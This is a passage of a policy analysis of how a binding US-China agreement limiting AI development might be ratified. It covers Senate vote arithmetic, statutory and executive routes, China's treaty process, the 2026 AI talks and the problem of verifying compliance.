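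Even if every Democrat in the new Senate supported a stricter bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Trump has already reminded Democrats that he can veto whatever they pass, and to override him they would need 11 Republican senators and around 31 Republicans in the House. Some Republicans might join them after a serious accident. Without one, Democrats would have to offer Trump something he wanted, perhaps by attaching AI rules to a bill he could not easily refuse, as Congress did in 1992 to stop nuclear tests.

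So far, there is much stronger evidence that public opinion can block what the AI industry wants than that it can produce a limit. Voters blocked data centres, and senators who shared their distrust blocked the moratorium on state laws. Both are easier than passing a national law, since the American system favours whoever wants to prevent something. That helped supporters of limits in 2025, but from January it will work against them.

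The leaders of both parties do support one AI restriction, a limit on chip exports to China. In November, allegations that a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia had helped restricted chips reach China prompted lawmakers to revive several export bills and try to attach them to the annual defence bill. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. Such a law would bind American companies and cost them sales, but its purpose is to hold back China, and it would not require the United States to give up any of its lead.

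## Could a binding AI agreement be ratified in the United States and China?

The United States has signed one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists the United States, then under President Joe Biden, among the first signatories, with Britain, Israel and the European Union.

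No president appears to have sent the convention to the Senate since. Trump is unlikely to do so, having declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Other signatories have also been slow to ratify the convention. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU doesn't count towards the three because it is not a member state. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists at least ten other signatories that have not ratified it, including Canada, Israel and Japan.

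The convention is a poor test of whether the Senate would accept a limit that reduced the United States' lead. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how powerful AI systems may become, it excludes national defence, and China has not signed it. But a new president can take no action on a predecessor's treaty, and that seems to have happened with this one.

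### Counting to 67

The Senate that meets in January 2027 will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. The 56 include two senators who only caucus with the party (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 100 senators vote and every Democrat supports an AI treaty, it will need 11 Republican votes, compared with 20 in the outgoing Senate.

Past Senate votes give a rough idea of how hard ratification would be. In 2010, a third of the Republicans who voted on New START supported it. If the same share of Republicans in the new Senate supported a treaty, they would provide 14 or 15 votes, enough to approve it even if three Democrats voted against it. But only 7 percent of Republicans supported the test ban treaty in 1999, and that share of the new Senate's Republicans would provide only three votes.

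Democratic presidents signed both of those treaties. Trump is due to stay in office until January 2029. Senate Republicans voted unanimously for the nuclear treaty that George W. Bush, the last Republican president before him, signed with Russia. If all 44 Republicans followed Trump, he would need only 23 Democrats. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that 17 Democratic senators urged him in September 2026 to seek an AI safety agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems. He could probably find six more, since even the Democrats who thought Bush's treaty was flimsy voted for it.

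This is an inference from seat counts, because nobody has drafted a treaty for senators to take positions on. A strict treaty would lose some Republicans even with Trump's support, but he could replace their votes with votes from the 56 Democrats who will be in the Senate. So the two-thirds rule looks like a smaller obstacle to an AI treaty than Trump himself. Democrats will run the Foreign Relations Committee and the Senate floor from January, so no Republican chair can hold up a treaty as Jesse Helms did with the nuclear test ban, but the Senate still can't vote on a treaty until the president submits it.

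### The 1972 shortcut

Congress approved the SALT I Interim Agreement, Nixon's first agreement limiting missile launchers, by ordinary statute. An AI agreement would be easier to pass this way than as a treaty. In the House, a majority is 218 votes when everyone votes, and Democrats will have at least 259 seats, so the agreement could pass even if 41 Democrats voted against it. In the Senate, supporters would need 60 votes to end debate, which would take four Republicans instead of the 11 needed for a treaty.

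The Interim Agreement lasted five years, while negotiators worked on a permanent treaty. A short term would suit an AI agreement too. Suppose the United States and China agreed to a two-year ban on training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Better methods could let companies build dangerous systems under that limit before the two years were over, so the governments would want to revise it anyway. Legislators who distrusted China would also risk less by approving a two-year limit than a permanent one. But a temporary limit gives both sides a reason to prepare for when it expires, perhaps by stockpiling chips.

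Congress can also use its approval to shape the next negotiation, as it did with Henry Jackson's amendment in 1972. In an AI resolution, hawks could require that any permanent treaty include inspections. Some senators would also object to approving the agreement by statute, since the Senate declared in the 1990s that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. That declaration cannot stop Congress and the president from enacting a statute, but it would give reluctant senators a respectable reason to vote no.

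### What Trump could agree to by himself

A president can set up a hotline without Congress. The first one between Washington and Moscow came from a 1963 agreement that took effect as soon as the two sides signed it. Limits are harder to adopt because a federal law first passed in 1961 requires a treaty or further legislation for militarily significant limits on American "armed forces or armaments".

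No court has decided whether this covers AI, so any answer is an inference from the wording. A ban on autonomous weapons would almost certainly fall under it, because they are armaments. A rule requiring human approval of major military operations is less clear, because it restricts how commanders use their forces without reducing those forces.

A ceiling on training commercial AI models is the hardest case. A company's chatbot is not an armament in the ordinary sense, but the same model may be able to break into foreign computer networks, and a ceiling on training would limit what the Pentagon could buy later. If a president openly defended the ceiling as a way to prevent an arms race, opponents could more easily argue that it needed Congress's approval. The president's lawyers could answer that the law restricts only what officials do under Acts of Congress, not the president's own constitutional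 powers.

Even if the president won that argument, American companies would have no legal duty to carry out the promise to China. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president acting alone could not turn an international obligation into domestic law when the treaty did not already have that effect. A president would therefore need authority under an existing statute to order a company to stop training a model. The emergency power in the proposed FRONTIER Act might provide that authority, but Congress has not passed the act.

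| Route | Votes needed from January 2027 | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 senators | The president has to send it to the Senate |
| Agreement approved by statute | 218 House members; 60 senators to end debate | 4 senators | The president has to negotiate it, and senators may insist on a treaty |
| President's own authority | None | None | Doubtful for arms limits, and weak against private companies |

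### Who could vouch for it, and for what price?

Most senators are not experts on AI and will look to a colleague who is. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, knows the subject well and was one of the 17 senators who wrote to Trump. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for standards for developing and testing AI, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". Their insistence on verification should help persuade doubtful colleagues. But Republicans would expect these senators to favour an agreement with China, so they would learn little from that support about whether the agreement was safe.

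A Republican who distrusts China would be more convincing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the public discussion of the AI talks, may be the best candidate inside the administration. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he is more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling it American chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, a former senator whose department helped draft the latest restrictions on chip sales, could also reassure Republicans. Neither Bessent nor Rubio has endorsed a binding limit on AI development.

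It is harder to name a Republican senator who might support a binding agreement. Josh Hawley has worked with a Democrat on letting victims of AI hacking sue, but a senator who wants to punish American companies may still not trust the Chinese government. Arms treaties have usually needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to pass, and an AI limit that affected the armed forces would probably need it too.

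No senator has publicly said what they would want in return for supporting an AI treaty, so we can only guess at their demands. Bessent's comments suggest they might want to protect the American lead in AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Hawks could well ask Trump to make such controls permanent in return for their votes.

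That would be a risky concession because it would hurt China. Russia seems not to have objected when Obama promised more money for American nuclear weapons, but China's Commerce Ministry has already threatened countermeasures over the latest chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A concession that won the 67th Senate vote could therefore lead China to reject the agreement. Funding military AI that the agreement did not cover might provoke less opposition abroad, but it would also undo some of the restraint. The dovish senators who asked for a pause might not accept that much military spending in return.

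### How China ratifies treaties

China's constitution gives the decision to ratify treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators that meets every couple of months. The president, currently Xi Jinping, then ratifies the treaty in accordance with the committee's decision. Under a 1990 law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many less important agreements.

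The Communist Party controls the National People's Congress Standing Committee, so a treaty that Xi wanted would be very unlikely to fail there. Party leaders, ministries and the military would argue over what to accept before then, mostly out of public view. Their disagreements can still leave a signed treaty unratified for a long time. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, as the United States did, and had not ratified it nearly three decades later.

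Chinese generals may have reasons to resist binding limits on military AI. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. A rule requiring human approval would slow those decisions. Goldfien argues that autocrats can settle with rivals more freely than elected leaders can. Xi may therefore have less of this freedom on military AI than Goldfien's argument implies, though there is no public evidence that generals have blocked anything.

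In public, Xi sounds keener on international rules than Trump does. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts their positions during their summit in Shenzhen in November. According to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". A government can endorse that goal without accepting any particular limit or inspection.

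Chinese diplomats have been more specific and more cautious about weapons. At a United Nations meeting in 2018, they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Such a treaty would let both militaries build the weapons and would depend on neither using them in a war.

China also has a competitive reason to hesitate. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, so a limit set at today's level could keep China behind the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, Chinese leaders have the most reason to accept a limit that slows American companies while China catches up, the kind of limit American senators would like least.

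### What the AI dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials held AI talks shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls them the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

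The ChinaTechNews article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", the term Trump now prefers for AI in general, while China's State Council refers to AI. Both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither promised to limit anything.

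The incident channel could reduce the serious danger of one government mistaking an AI accident for an attack. If AI agents built by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it was an accident. But according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the governments still had to decide what counts as an incident and who would answer the calls. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. An American president who wanted a reliable channel with China would therefore have a reason to support more regulation at home.

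On 10 November Bessent outlined plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

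After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced something closer to a limit. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations count as major. Even cursory approval might satisfy the understanding, such as a general approving a list of a thousand targets in one minute.

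Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. KJZZ describes the announcement as a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. A day earlier, he had opposed global regulation at the summit. He may see a deal between two leaders as different from rules that many countries write together, or he may not have settled on a position.

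The dialogue has therefore produced promises to talk, a planned hotline and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but no binding limits. McGuire thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also suggests that Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. That confidence might not make him willing to accept a treaty, which, unlike talks, could require the United States to give up some of its lead.

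### Would voters restrain only one side?

Opponents of a binding agreement can argue that in practice it would constrain only the United States. If an American laboratory broke a limit, its employees might tell journalists, members of Congress could demand documents, and voters could punish the president. Chinese citizens have far fewer ways to discover a violation and cannot vote their government out. Public pressure to reach an agreement is also one-sided, because many Chinese people seem to want their government to regulate AI but cannot use elections to demand it.

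Nuclear history gives this objection some support. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American intelligence discovered it in 1983, but Soviet leaders did not admit the violation until 1989. The country had no opposition party or free press that could force them to admit it sooner.

American voters have not held their government very firmly to its arms treaties. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2019 Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan had signed, after accusing Russia of breaking it. Neither president asked the Senate to vote on leaving. Chinese leaders can therefore complain that an agreement with one American president may not survive the next. Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center, expects the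 new Congress to bring Beijing more uncertainty, though within limits.

Supporters can reply that negotiators should write reciprocity into the agreement. It could take effect only after both countries had ratified it, and either could suspend its obligations if the other violated the agreement. The Senate could go further and attach a condition that the American limit would lapse unless the president certified every year that China was complying. The 1992 law that stopped American nuclear tests included a rougher version of this idea, allowing testing to resume if another country tested.

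These conditions would free the United States from a promise China had openly broken, but they do much less about a secret violation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden training project takes a year and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of discovering it in each three-month period. The chance that it finishes undetected is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. If the inspectors' chance is only 10 percent per period, the chance of finishing undetected rises to about 66 percent. Senators would therefore care more about the inspectors' access than about the wording of the withdrawal clause.

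Inspectors might also discover the project late. If they found it after nine months, China would have done nine months of work that American companies had not. The United States could restart sooner by keeping researchers and computers ready, much as Kennedy promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. China would presumably do the same, so both countries would be able to abandon the limit quickly.

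China would also want the same access to American data centres that American inspectors received in Chinese ones. Companies would worry about stolen designs, and the hawks whose votes the treaty needed would worry about espionage. Negotiators might reduce the risk with equipment that measured how much computing a data centre did without revealing what the computing was for. Otherwise, supporters would have to persuade at least some Republicans to let Chinese officials into America's most advanced AI laboratories.
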